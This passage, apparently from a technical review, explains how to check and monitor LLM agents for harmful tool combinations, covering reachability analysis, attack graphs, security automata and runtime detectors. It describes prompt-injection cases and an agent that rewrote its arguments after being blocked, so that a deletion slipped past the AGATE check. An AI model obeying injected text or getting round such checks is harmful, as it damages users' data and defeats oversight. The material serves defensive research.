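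These numbers are illustrative and don't come from real attacks. The assumption that the attacker gains steadily over time also fits some tool combinations poorly. It suits an intruder who uses a company's servers for as long as possible. But an agent that emails a confidential document to a competitor gives the attacker the full benefit at once, and repairing the agent an hour later doesn't undo the leak. A defense against that kind of harm only helps if it stops the attack before the final tool call.

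### Categories of attack without a published defence

An attacker who needs only one success can look for kinds of attack that defenders have neglected. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts 116 papers published between 2021 and April 2026 into 28 categories, which combine seven parts of an agent system, such as its memory, tools and outside suppliers, with four timescales. The first three timescales are one model call, one session and several sessions, and the fourth covers attacks that involve gradual drift or a hidden trigger.

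Chu found no defence for seven of the 28 categories. Three cover attacks on the underlying model that go beyond a single call. Two involve drift or hidden triggers, one in tool use and one in the coordination of several agents. The last two cover attacks through suppliers, one across sessions and one involving drift or hidden triggers.

An empty category doesn't prove that an attacker has a way in. Chu counts documented attacks in only three of the seven, although the true number appears to be at least four, because the survey separately describes published attacks that hide triggers in models. Chu also sorted all the papers alone, and gives the number of defence papers as 18 in one place and 15 in another. The survey largely leaves out defences that companies use but don't publish, so some of the gaps may not exist in practice.

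The other 21 categories aren't necessarily safe either, because Chu recorded each defence's claimed coverage, not whether it works. None of the ten benchmarks in the survey tests attacks across sessions, though Jiang and colleagues tested some with memory attacks that the survey doesn't include. Chu counts attacks on tool use across sessions as covered only because a person could review the agent's actions, and warns that such reviews get worse as their number grows.

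## Checking combinations without listing every sequence

The number of possible tool-call sequences grows exponentially with their length, but the work of checking them doesn't have to. If an agent keeps every capability it gains, a defender doesn't need to look at individual sequences to work out everything the agent could ever do. A capability can be something the agent holds, such as a password, or can do, such as sending an email.

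The defender first writes one or more rules for each tool, stating what it requires and what it provides. For example, a download tool requires a web address and provides a file. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) describes tools this way and adds their results to a state that only grows.

An agent's reachable set is everything it could obtain or do by combining its tools in any order. The defender can compute it in four steps:

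1. List the agent's starting capabilities.
2. Find every rule whose requirements are all on the list.
3. Add what those rules provide.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing new appears.

Using one rule never prevents the use of another, so the defender can apply all the available rules at once and ignore their order. This covers every possible sequence. The first call in any sequence requires only starting capabilities, so the procedure adds its results to the list. The second call requires only what is now on the list, so the procedure adds its results too, and the same applies to every later call.

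Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a formal definition. If A is the set of starting capabilities, the reachable set cl(A) is the smallest set that contains A and, for every rule whose requirements it contains, also contains that rule's results. An efficient program counts each rule's unmet requirements and lowers the count whenever one of them becomes available. For n capabilities and m rules with at most k requirements each, the number of steps is on the order of

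n + m × k

With 200 capabilities and 150 rules of up to three requirements each, this comes to about 650, however many call sequences the tools allow.

Logicians had analysed this procedure by 1976 as a form of automatic inference, and Spera's *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) translates the problem into a standard database language. The result is easy to update when a rule is added. If the new rule requires something outside the reachable set, nothing changes. Otherwise, the defender adds the rule's results to the set and continues the procedure from there.

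### Three capabilities that are harmful only together

Suppose a company's agent can fetch an encrypted backup of the payroll, look up the backup's password, and send messages to outsiders. The company wants to make sure that no outsider can read the payroll. Five rules describe the situation:

- With the backup and the password, the agent can read the payroll.
- If the agent can read the payroll and send messages, an outsider can read it too.
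- With the backup and messages, the agent can give an outsider the backup.
- With the password and messages, the agent can give an outsider the password.
- An outsider who has both the backup and the password can read the payroll.

| Starting capabilities | What becomes reachable | Can an outsider read the payroll? |
|---|---|---|
| Backup and password | The agent can read the payroll | No |
| Backup and messages | An outsider has the encrypted backup | No |
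| Password and messages | An outsider has the password | No |
| All three | All of the above | Yes |

A defender who checks only pairs would approve all three pairs and miss the leak. The reachability procedure finds it in two rounds. The first adds the three results in the upper rows, and the second adds the forbidden outcome. The procedure also finds two routes to that outcome, so stopping the agent from decrypting the backup wouldn't be enough, because it could still send the backup and the password separately.

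Checking agents one at a time can fail for the same reason. Suppose two agents can send messages, and one has the backup while the other has the password. Each is safe by itself, but an outsider who receives both the backup and the password can read the payroll, even if the agents never communicate with each other.

Spera uses an example with only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, to prove that two agents can be safe separately but unsafe when combined. The single rule is that u₁ and u₂ together produce f, which is forbidden. An agent with only u₁ or only u₂ is safe, but an agent with both can reach f. This can't happen if every rule has just one requirement, because anything reachable from the combined capabilities would then be reachable from one agent's capabilities alone. Spera acknowledges that this effect was already familiar in logic and computer security.

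Rules with several requirements appear to be common. Spera reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks contained at least one such rule. A defender who only maps which tool can feed which other tool will therefore probably misdescribe many agents. The runs were ordinary tasks, so the figure doesn't measure how often several capabilities combine to cause harm.

### Minimal unsafe sets

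A minimal unsafe set is a set of capabilities that together allow a forbidden outcome, where removing any one of them makes the set safe. In the payroll example, the only such set consists of the backup, the password and the messages. Any larger set that contains a minimal unsafe set is also unsafe, so a defender with a complete list of the minimal ones would know exactly which combinations to avoid.

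Finding one minimal unsafe set is easy. The defender starts with an unsafe set, tries removing each capability in turn, and leaves it out if the remaining set is still unsafe. For an agent with 50 starting capabilities, this takes 50 reachability computations.

Testing whether a given set is minimal is just as easy. One computation checks that the set is unsafe, and one more per capability checks that removing it makes the set safe. The payroll example needs four computations.

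The test above is fast, so Spera's claim that it is coNP-complete can't be true unless P equals coNP, meaning that every problem in coNP has a fast solution. Nobody knows a fast general method for any coNP-complete problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Spera's proof assumes that it is hard to check whether a set shares at least one element with each of several other sets and would no longer do so if any element were removed. A program can check this quickly too, by removing one element at a time and testing what remains.

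The three-capability example disproves another of Spera's theorems. According to the theorem, the number of capabilities an agent gains is submodular, which means that an addition never contributes more to a larger set than to a smaller one. An agent that starts with nothing gains one capability from adding either u₁ or u₂ alone. It gains three from adding both, because f appears as well. Once the agent has u₁, adding u₂ therefore contributes two capabilities instead of one.

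This matters because Spera uses the theorem to guarantee good results from a greedy method, which picks the capability that adds the most at each step. Suppose capabilities A and B unlock 100 others together but nothing separately, while C and D each unlock one more. A greedy method limited to two choices picks C and D and gains four capabilities, although A and B would have gained 102. A defender who ranks tools by what each adds alone could overlook the most dangerous pair for the same reason.

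There is also a gap in Spera's proof that a certain audit finds every capability an agent can safely acquire. The proof assumes that each new capability completes the requirements of some rule, but u₁ doesn't complete any rule's requirements until the agent also has u₂. These errors don't affect the definition of the reachable set, the procedure for computing it or the payroll example.

However, the number of minimal unsafe sets can be an obstacle. If an attack has five stages and any of ten tools can perform each one, there are 10⁵ = 100,000 minimal unsafe sets. With 25 stages and two tools for each, there are 2²⁵, or about 33.6 million, although the agent still has only 50 tools. Spera suggests computing the list in advance and checking each new group of agents against it, but when the list is this long, computing the group's reachable set directly is much faster.

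### Attack graphs for computer networks

Network security researchers dealt with combinations of attack steps long before AI agents existed. In *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (1998), Phillips and Swiler used attack graphs, which map the possible steps of an attack, to find the routes that were most likely to succeed or took the attacker the least effort.

In 2002, Sheyner and colleagues published a way to build attack graphs automatically, in a paper that also appears in Longstaff and Wing (2004), *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*. In their example, an intruder wants full control of a database server behind a firewall. One route has four steps:

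1. Take over another machine behind the firewall through a flaw in its login service.
2. Write a file that makes the database server trust this machine.
3. Log in to the database server from the trusted machine, without a password.
4. Use a flaw in a program on the database server to gain full control.

The third step is normally legitimate, like the permitted calls in a compositional attack. The network's alarm system monitored connections from outside but not between the two machines, so only the first step could trigger it.

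Sheyner and colleagues described the network as a list of facts, such as which machines could connect and what access the intruder had. They then used a model checker, a program that explores a system's possible states, to find every route to the intruder's goal. The 91-bit description allowed about 2.5 × 10²⁷ states, but only 101 were reachable. The analysis took about five seconds.

A larger version had two more machines and four more types of attack step. Its description took 229 bits, and its graph had 5,948 states and 68,364 links. Building the graph took two hours, but exploring the states took only five minutes of that.

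In *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (2002), Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik argued that such graphs contain far more detail than a defender needs. Each node in the earlier graph describes the whole network, so taking the same steps in different orders can create many more nodes. Ammann and colleagues instead gave each fact its own node, so the larger example needs at most 229 nodes.

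Their algorithm works like the reachability procedure. It marks the facts that the intruder can make true in one step, then those that take two, and so on. It relies on monotonicity, the assumption that no step takes away the intruder's ability to perform another. Under this assumption, the number of operations grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the size of the network.

Ammann and colleagues compared the sizes of the graphs but didn't report how long their method took on the larger example. They also worked through a network much like the original small one, with 60 facts and 30 possible attack steps. Only eight of those steps contributed to the intruder's goal, and they formed three minimal attacks. All three ended with the intruder exploiting the flaw on the database server, so fixing that flaw would have stopped them all.

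### Blocking every route at once

Routes often share a link that the defender can block. If every step has a single requirement and the defender can block each link separately, the routes form a network like roads between two cities. A minimum cut is the set of links that separates the start from the goal with the least total burden to the defender. Standard algorithms find it quickly, even when there are enormously many routes.

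Suppose ten tools bring outside text into an agent, each can save it in any of five folders, and one tool runs scripts from those folders. This creates 50 routes from outside text to a running script. Removing the script tool blocks them all. If the developer needs that tool, so that losing it would be as disruptive as blocking 20 other links, the defender can instead stop it from using the five folders. That blocks five links and is less disruptive than removing all ten tools that bring in outside text.

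*PACE* (2026), a system for controlling agents' tool calls, applies the same mathematics to a single call. It calculates whether it would be less disruptive to block the call or the untrusted data that flows into it. When the model itself has chosen the call, blocking the data is rarely both possible and less disruptive, so the result is often just to block the call.

The problem becomes much harder if one measure blocks several links at once, or if steps have several requirements. When steps have several requirements, the defender has to remove at least one capability from every minimal unsafe set. A collection of capabilities that does this is a hitting set. Suppose an agent has four minimal unsafe sets:

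- Web browsing and a shell
- Web browsing, private files and email
- Private files and public posting
- A shell and public posting

No single capability appears in all four combinations. Removing web browsing and public posting makes the agent safe, and so does removing private files and the shell. A developer would probably choose the first option for a coding agent, which needs files and a shell to do its work.

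Finding the smallest hitting set is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Jha, Sheyner and Wing (2002), in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, showed that choosing the fewest attack steps to block is essentially the same problem. They also gave an example of a small graph with exponentially many sets of attack steps.

If the list of sets is short enough to write down, a greedy method gives a reasonable approximation. It repeatedly removes the capability that appears in the most remaining sets. If no capability appears in more than ten sets, the method removes at most about 2.9 times as many capabilities as the smallest hitting set contains. If the limit is 100 sets, the factor is about 5.2. The guarantee failed for Spera's greedy method, but it holds here because the number of sets covered by a group of capabilities really is submodular.

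A defender can also build the list of minimal unsafe sets gradually. After finding a few, the defender removes a hitting set (at least one capability from each) and recomputes what the agent can reach. If the agent can still reach the forbidden outcome, the remaining capabilities contain another minimal unsafe set, which the defender adds to the list before repeating the process. The process ends when the agent can no longer reach the outcome, which may happen long before the list is complete.

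Testing a proposed set of defences is much easier than finding the smallest set that works. Jha and colleagues delete the links that the defences would block and check whether the attacker's goal is still reachable, which takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

The defender should also check that every measure is necessary. Sheyner and colleagues proposed blocking attack steps one at a time until the intruder can no longer succeed, but this can leave unnecessary blocks in place. If the first block has nothing to do with the intruder's goal, the procedure never removes it. The defender can fix this by trying to lift each block in turn at the end and restoring it only if the intruder could then succeed.

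A cut that works in theory may be hard to enforce. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) analyses hidden compromises that can spread between agents and wait for a trigger. It identifies six conditions that the attack needs, so removing any one of them would stop it, but some are easier to control than others. A reliable authorization check outside the agents blocks every route by itself. Without one, the defender has to close several routes, such as messages between agents and the channel that carries the trigger.

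### Rules that depend on order

Reachability ignores order, so it is too strict for an agent that needs to send messages and later read a secret. To allow that order but forbid the reverse, a defender needs a rule that depends on what the agent has already done.

Such a rule doesn't have to store the whole history. A security automaton, which Schneider described in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), is a monitor that keeps only a current state and updates it at each step. A rule against sending anything after reading a secret needs two states:

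| Current state | The agent tries to read a secret | The agent tries to send a message | The agent tries anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No secret read | Allow, and change to "secret read" | Allow | Allow |
| Secret read | Allow | Block | Allow |

This monitor stores only one bit, however long the session lasts. A defender can run several rules at once and block a call if any rule forbids it. Ten two-state rules have 1,024 combined states but need only ten bits of memory.

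Schneider's original monitors stop the whole program when it is about to break a rule. *More Enforceable Security Policies* describes monitors that can also suppress or insert individual actions. Suppressing an action is closer to what a harness does when it refuses one tool call and lets the agent continue.

Schneider also worked out which rules a monitor can't enforce. A monitor can act only on what has happened so far in the current run, so it can forbid an action but can't guarantee that something will eventually happen. For instance, once a customer has paid, it can block everything the seller tries to do except deliver the goods, but it can't make the seller deliver them.

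A monitor also can't exactly enforce a rule that no message may reveal a secret. Whether a message does so depends on what the agent would have written if the secret had been different, and the monitor observes only one run. The two-state rule is a stricter substitute that prevents the leak but also blocks harmless messages, such as a meeting request sent after the agent has read a confidential contract.

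The rule works only if the defender has identified every way of reading a secret and every way of sending data, including less obvious ones such as image addresses and domain name records. The monitor's state also has to last as long as the data does. If each session starts in "no secret read", the agent can save a secret in its memory during one session and send it in the next. Schneider adds that the program must not be able to change the monitor's state, so an agent with a shell shouldn't have access to the file where the harness stores that state.

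### Where the description of the tools falls short

A reachability check can give the wrong result if its rules omit real links between tools or include links that don't exist. If the defender forgets that loading an image can send data, the check may pass an unsafe agent. Automated analysis makes such omissions too, as SCAN-MCP did when its filters discarded real tool chains. Links that don't exist make harmless combinations look dangerous.

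The rules also have to account for arguments that matter, such as which file a tool reads. A separate rule for every file would be unmanageable, so the defender has to group files and destinations, for example by who may read them.

General tools make the results much less informative. An accurate rule for a shell, for example, adds most capabilities to the reachable set at once. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) examined a real agent's tools and found that, for half the kinds of effect it considered, removing the dedicated tools didn't reduce what the agent could do. Without its network tools, the agent could still reach the network through Bash, a shell. Some of the paper's classifications may be wrong, because they come from an agent's reading of the tool descriptions, not an audit of the code.

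A sandbox that restricts the shell's access to files and the network lets the defender describe more precisely what the shell can do, but it has to cover every route to those resources. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that removing capabilities reliably reduces an agent's reach only if an independent check controls all of its actions.

Sub-agents and scheduled tasks are easy to overlook. According to *Reachability, Not Observation*, blocking a tool that starts a sub-agent with the same tools doesn't change what the original agent can reach. An agent with a scheduling tool can look harmless while idle, even though it has already scheduled an action for the next day.

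A reachability check also doesn't measure whether the model would make the calls. An email assistant meets Willison's three conditions for data theft, so the forbidden outcome is reachable even if nearly every attack on the model fails. The check is therefore more useful for comparing sets of tools than for estimating how likely an attack is to succeed.

### Capabilities that expire

Many permissions don't last. A password may work only once, or a person may approve a single payment. The reachability procedure treats both as permanent, so it may find attacks that would fail in practice.

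Ammann and colleagues argue that this simplification is often reasonable. In one of their examples, an attack crashes a login service that later steps might need, but an intruder with full control of the machine can usually restart it. In another, forwarding traffic to one machine uses up a connection point that the intruder also needs for a second machine, but the intruder can switch back and forth. Their laboratory had spent more than a year modelling attacks from security courses and hadn't found one that made the assumption less plausible than these examples did.

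Agents probably break this assumption more often, since defenders deliberately use approvals and access rights that expire. But if the rules are otherwise complete, assuming that an agent keeps every capability can cause only false alarms, not missed attacks, because an agent that can't reach a forbidden outcome with all its capabilities can't reach it after losing some. The defender also has to treat any requirement that something be absent, such as a requirement that a file has not yet been scanned, as always met.

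Harm can also involve loss. In the earlier example of the destroyed patent application, the defender can record "original deleted" and "archive deleted" as facts that the agent makes true, then add a rule that the document is destroyed when both are true. This may again cause false alarms, because someone might restore the original before the agent deletes the archive.

Tracking expiry exactly brings back the exponential problem. If each of 50 capabilities can appear and disappear, the agent can be in up to 2⁵⁰ (about 1.1 quadrillion) different states. The defender can no longer merge these states into one growing list, because a step that is possible in one state may be impossible in another.

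### Agents that create tools or grant rights

The procedure must end because there are finitely many capabilities to add. It might not end if an agent can write new tools, start new agents and give them access rights. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) studied a general version of this problem in *Protection in Operating Systems*.

"Protection in Operating Systems" describes a computer's permissions as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file or other object. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over the object, such as reading or owning it. Commands check whether certain rights are present and, if they are, add or delete rights, or create or destroy rows and columns. For example, a file's owner can run a command that lets another user read it. A system is safe for a particular right if no sequence of commands can put that right in a cell that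 didn't already contain it.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide this for every system. Their proof uses the table to simulate a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each row represents one position on the tape, and the rights in the table record the symbols and the machine's current state. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new row. The right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can determine for every machine whether that will happen.

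If commands can't create anything, an algorithm can solve the problem, because there are only finitely many possible tables. The problem is still PSPACE-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases. Harrison and colleagues also proved that the problem is decidable when each command makes only one change, but they considered such systems unrealistic.

Despite their result, a defender may still be able to prove that a particular system with changing permissions is safe, or restrict the commands enough to make safety easier to check. *Foundational Results*, a chapter in a computer security textbook, contrasts the result with a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder described in the same year. An algorithm can decide whether that system is secure in time proportional to its size.

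A company can therefore avoid the general problem by fixing an agent's tools and rights before it starts work. If the agent needs to create tools, the harness can block each new one until a reachability check has included it. Each check then covers a finite set of tools, but it needs an accurate description of the new tool, and the only description available may be one the agent wrote.

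## Detecting a harmful sequence while it runs

A reachability check can show that an agent could do harm, but its owner may need the tools anyway. An email assistant that can't read or send messages is of little use. The defender then has to recognise an attack during the session. Extra instructions to the model are a weak way to do this, because their effect faded when STAC's attacker could try again.

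Detectors that run alongside the agent differ mainly in what they examine.

| What the detector examines | Input | Decision | What it has to store | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call or result | A proposed call, or the text a tool returned | Whether this item looks malicious | Nothing | Misses harm that lies in the combination |
| The whole trajectory | All calls, arguments and results so far | Whether the session has become harmful | The session's history or a summary of it | Long sessions are expensive to re-read and can bury the important steps |
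| The origin of data | A proposed call and a record of earlier inputs | Whether data from this source may go to this destination | A label or fingerprint for everything the agent has read | Loses track of reworded data and blocks some legitimate reuse |

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 sessions, ten of which are attacks, and a detector catches 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions. It would catch nine or ten of the attacks and flag about 1,000 harmless sessions, so fewer than one in 100 alerts would point to an actual attack.

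More generally, let b be the share of sessions that are attacks, d the share of attacks the detector catches, and f its false alarm rate, the share of harmless sessions it flags. The share of alerts that are real is then

b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

| False alarm rate per session | False alerts | Real alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9.5 | 8.7% |
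| 0.01% | 10 | 9.5 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 9.5 | 90% |

Catching every attack instead of 95% of them would hardly change these shares. With a 1% false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real attacks would rise from 0.94% to 0.99%.

People judging a detector tend to overlook how rare its target is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gave the example of a small computer network that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave about ten records each, so about one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that catches every intrusion record can flag only about one harmless record in 100,000. If it flags one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real.

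Axelsson had no data on how security staff respond to false alarms, but cited studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships. These suggest that most people would stop trusting a system by the time half its alarms were false. Burglars have long been advised to exploit this distrust by tripping the alarm during normal working hours, when the guards are used to it going off for no reason.

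### Errors add up over a session

A detector that checks every call has many chances to raise a false alarm, and these add up in the same way as an attacker's repeated attempts. If errors are independent, a detector with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per call flags 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 4.9%, of harmless 50-call sessions. In the company with 100,000 sessions, that would mean almost 4,900 false alerts if every session had 50 calls. To flag only 1% of such sessions, the detector can wrongly flag at most one harmless call in 5,000.

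Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured how false alarms add up over a task when small classifiers screen each tool result for prompt injection. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, without any attack. One detector from the company ProtectAI flagged 12.1% of the harmless results, which would have stopped 34.0% of the tasks. The tasks averaged 3.5 results each, so if the errors were independent, they would have stopped about 36%.

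A detector's errors can also cluster in certain tasks. Meta's first Prompt Guard model flagged 31.9% of the results but would have stopped only 53.6% of the tasks, compared with about 74% if its errors had been independent. Clustering means that fewer tasks are stopped overall, but some kinds of task may hardly ever finish.

The best detector in the comparison, from Horizon-Labs, flagged none of the 339 harmless results, but its actual false alarm rate could still be almost 0.9%. At that rate, about 36% of 50-call sessions would contain at least one false alarm. On a second benchmark, τ-bench, it flagged 0.7% of results. Results on short benchmark tasks are therefore weak evidence of how often a detector would interrupt a long coding session.

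A second review can remove some false alarms. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), a language model first checks each call against the agent's rules, then reviews every suspected violation and rejects those based on a rule that doesn't apply. If such a review independently rejected 90% of false alarms, the share of harmless 50-call sessions flagged would fall from 4.9% to 0.5%. However, *AgentPolicyForge* uses the same model for both steps, so the model may repeat its mistakes. The second review can also dismiss a real attack.

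### Detectors that examine one item at a time

According to *AgentTrust* (2026), most guardrails in commercial use judge one call at a time. They are easy to add because they need no changes to the model and no record of the session. But their detection rates depend heavily on the kind of text they receive. Liu tested fifteen detectors after setting each one's threshold to flag 1% of harmless inputs. The table shows the share of injections that each of four detectors caught.

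| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

BIPIA hides instructions in emails, tables and answers to programming questions, while the other two benchmarks use the records and confirmations that agents' tools return. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, which probably explains its high score on that benchmark. At its normal threshold, PIGuard classified the message "Password updated." as an attack with complete confidence. Liu concludes that a company should test detectors on its own agent's tool results.

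The attacks in these tests were fixed in advance, so an attacker who adapted to a particular detector would probably succeed more often. Even a perfect detector of injected text would miss the patent application that a user destroys through three ordinary requests, because no tool result contains injected text.

### Detectors that read the whole trajectory

The simplest way to connect several calls is to look for known harmful sequences. *AgentTrust* checks for seven, including data theft, credential harvesting and data destruction, and can raise an alert when only part of a sequence has occurred. Like a security automaton, such a detector can track how much of each sequence has occurred without storing the whole session. It can't detect a sequence that nobody has listed, such as the one in which altered skills hid a drug warning from a doctor.

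A language model can judge unfamiliar sequences by reading everything the agent has done so far, but this takes a lot of computation in long sessions. If a session grows by 2,000 tokens per call, it reaches 100,000 tokens after 50 calls. *AgentTrust* describes that as typical for Claude Code. A detector that re-reads the whole session at every call will have processed 2.55 million tokens by then. Reusing earlier computation can reduce this work, but only if the earlier text stays the same.

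Many tests of trajectory detectors don't measure whether an alert comes in time. *ATBench* (2026), for example, requires one verdict on a finished trajectory and doesn't mark the step at which it became unsafe. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced a dataset of coding sessions with the first harmful step marked. The violations include data theft, destructive actions and hidden backdoors. The detectors judged each step's action before it ran, using only that step and the earlier ones.

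The main test had 108 harmful sessions and 108 harmless ones. An alert counts as timely if it comes at the first harmful step or within the next three steps.

| Detector | Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged | Timely alerts, as a share of sessions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 23% |
| 23 kinds of behavioural rule | 24.1% | 25.0% | 8% |
| Language model (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95.4% | 5.6% | 89% |
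| Text patterns, then the model if unsure | 75.9% | 44.4% | 40% |

The text patterns caught most harmful sessions, but largely by accident. On average they raised the alert five steps before anything harmful happened, and their timing was no better than picking a step at random. Running them before the language model to save money gave much worse results than using the model alone.

Felicia and colleagues also calculated that if 8.1% of sessions were harmful, 60% of the language model's alerts would be real, compared with 9% of alerts from the text patterns. Attacks may be far rarer. If ten sessions in 100,000 were harmful, only about one in 590 of the language model's alerts would be real. The model's false alarm rate of 5.6% is also uncertain because it is based on just six false alarms. The true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 12%.

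The choice of model changes the balance between catching harmful sessions and flagging harmless ones. OpenAI's o4-mini flagged only 0.9% of harmless sessions but caught 88% of harmful ones. Claude Opus 4 gave slightly more timely alerts than GPT-4.1-mini, but cost 50 times as much and caught slightly fewer harmful sessions. All of these models are old, and newer ones may do better on every measure.

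*DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) also reads whole trajectories, but with a much smaller detector, a network with fewer than two million trainable parameters on top of an existing text encoder. For each step, the network receives the tool, its arguments and result, the agent's stated reasoning, and facts about the destination, such as whether an email address is outside the user's contacts. It then judges the session as a whole and labels each step as harmless, as the point where the injection entered, as serving the attacker, or as containing an injection that the agent resisted.

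DriftNet caught 763 of 775 successful attacks (98.5%) and flagged 14 of the 947 other sessions (1.5%). It flagged none of the 218 sessions in which the agent had resisted an injection. In most of the attacks it missed, the agent read the attacker's instruction, carried on with its task and obeyed several steps later. DriftNet caught 93.2% of these delayed attacks, compared with 17.1% for a simple model that counted features such as outside recipients and suspicious words.

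These results probably overstate how well DriftNet would work in practice. One language model generated all the sessions, which averaged fewer than six steps. The data are also flawed, because just looking up which fictional user and contacts a session belongs to classifies 86% of sessions correctly. Pinjari and Saint-Germain acknowledge that DriftNet's text input could contain the same clue.

### Following data from source to sink

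When the coding agent in an earlier example saved a downloaded script, the file lost the record of where it came from. A defender can preserve that record with taint, a label that follows data or marks a session to show that it involves sensitive or untrusted material. If the saved file inherits the label "from an unknown website", a detector can recognise that running the file means running a stranger's code. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes several recent defences that follow data this way.

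Ordinary programs copy data in ways that software can follow exactly, but language models don't. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, identify three ways in which an agent can break the link between source and sink:

- The model rewords the data. For example, it turns a confidential patient note into polished sentences in a research memo.
- The data influences a decision without appearing in the result. A web page might persuade the agent to send its findings to a different address, without any of the page's text appearing in what it sends.
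- The agent stores the data in one session and uses it in another, after the labels from the first session have disappeared.

Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint to handle all three. It compares meanings as well as exact words, and it saves labels along with anything the agent stores in memory. To detect hidden influence, it replaces the suspicious source with neutral text and checks whether the agent would still have made the call.

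On 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks, NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the flows from a source to a sink, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. It added an average of 0.25 seconds per unit of execution. Its developers also wrote the benchmark, basing it on the same three problems that NeuroTaint addresses. A person still has to decide which flows are harmful, since some are intended, as when an assistant that summarises web pages lets their content reach its report.

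NeuroTaint works from logs after the session, whereas AuthGraph, described in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026), checks calls before they run. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel, and an attacker has added a line to a hotel listing that tells the agent to use the flight code EVIL-123. Booking a flight is part of the task, so a check on the tool alone would allow the call.

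AuthGraph first has a language model work out which tools may supply each important argument. This model receives only the user's request and the list of tools, so text in a hotel listing can't influence it. It specifies that the flight code must come from the flight search. When the agent tries to book EVIL-123, AuthGraph looks for that code in the flight search results, doesn't find it and blocks the booking.

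With GPT-4o as the agent, AuthGraph reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 40% to 1%, and the agent completed 76% of its tasks. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, the rate fell from 39% to 2%, but the agent completed only 51%. The check doesn't help if the attacker corrupts the flight search itself, because the false code then comes from the approved source.

### AGATE's checks on authorization and origin

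AGATE checks both who authorized an action and where its data came from. It works inside the harness, and no language model takes part in its decisions. When a proposed call crosses a protected boundary, for instance by sending data outside, AGATE applies four kinds of check:

1. **Authorization:** The operator's settings or a genuine approval in the harness must cover the call. An approval applies to one session and one exact set of arguments. By default, it lasts 30 minutes and allows three uses.
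2. **Data origin:** AGATE records the paths of files the agent reads and fingerprints of 12-character pieces of their text. It compares these with the call's arguments and applies the operator's rules about which data may go where.
3. **Known patterns:** AGATE blocks six dangerous types of command, such as wiping logs or running encoded shell commands.
4. **Repetition:** A second call with the same target needs new approval.

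Text that the agent reads can never create an approval in AGATE. In one test, a file in the agent's memory claimed that the user had approved all future refunds. When the operator hadn't permitted any tools in advance, AGATE denied a refund because no real approval existed. But if the operator has permitted a tool in general, the call passes the authorization check and AGATE has to rely on its other checks.

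The evaluation includes 153 attack-chain records. Each documents an attack that an agent carried out or refused, so the total is not the number of attacks AGATE stopped. Some records involve only one step. Of the 153, 76 come from incidents and earlier studies, 49 from tests of how an attack's presentation affects the agent, and 28 from an effort to cover more kinds of attack. Without AGATE, when the attack's story was openly malicious, agents carried it out in 12 of 46 runs and refused in 24. When the attack resembled routine work, they carried it out in 23 of 52 runs and refused in nine. The two groups used different scenarios, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

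The team then monitored 252 runs, covering 63 scenarios twice on each of two harnesses. AGATE could block calls in DeepSeek Harness but only record them in OpenCode. Twelve scenarios targeted a business action such as a refund or a deletion. The agent made the targeted call at least once in all twelve scenarios on OpenCode, but in only two on DeepSeek Harness. The difference is encouraging, but the harnesses differ in other ways, and the agent may never have attempted the call in some scenarios.

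One of the two calls on DeepSeek Harness was a legitimate message to the right person. The other was a real failure. The task was to clean up a mailbox, and a forged note claimed that the user had approved permanent deletion. AGATE denied the first attempt because the arguments matched text from an untrusted source. The agent then rewrote the arguments without any further action by the attacker. They no longer matched, so the call to a simulated deletion tool went through.

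AGATE also denied eight calls in six of eleven harmless file-processing tasks. It denied five because they reused text from a file, although the agent had a good reason to do so, and two because it confused files with similar names. The eighth call did break the operator's rule. *AGATE* doesn't report how many of the six tasks failed because of these denials.

AGATE missed the deletion and raised most of its false alarms because it compares text without accounting for why the agent is using it. Looser matching would catch more rewritten arguments but block more legitimate reuse. More precise rules can sometimes reduce both kinds of error. For example, AGATE at first also checked the descriptions that agents attach to shell commands, and limiting the check to the text that a command uses removed four false denials.

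The evaluation doesn't measure how long AGATE delays each call. AGATE took 0.24 seconds to rebuild its records from 5,033 stored events, but that is a different task from checking a call while the agent waits.

### Harm spread over sessions and agents

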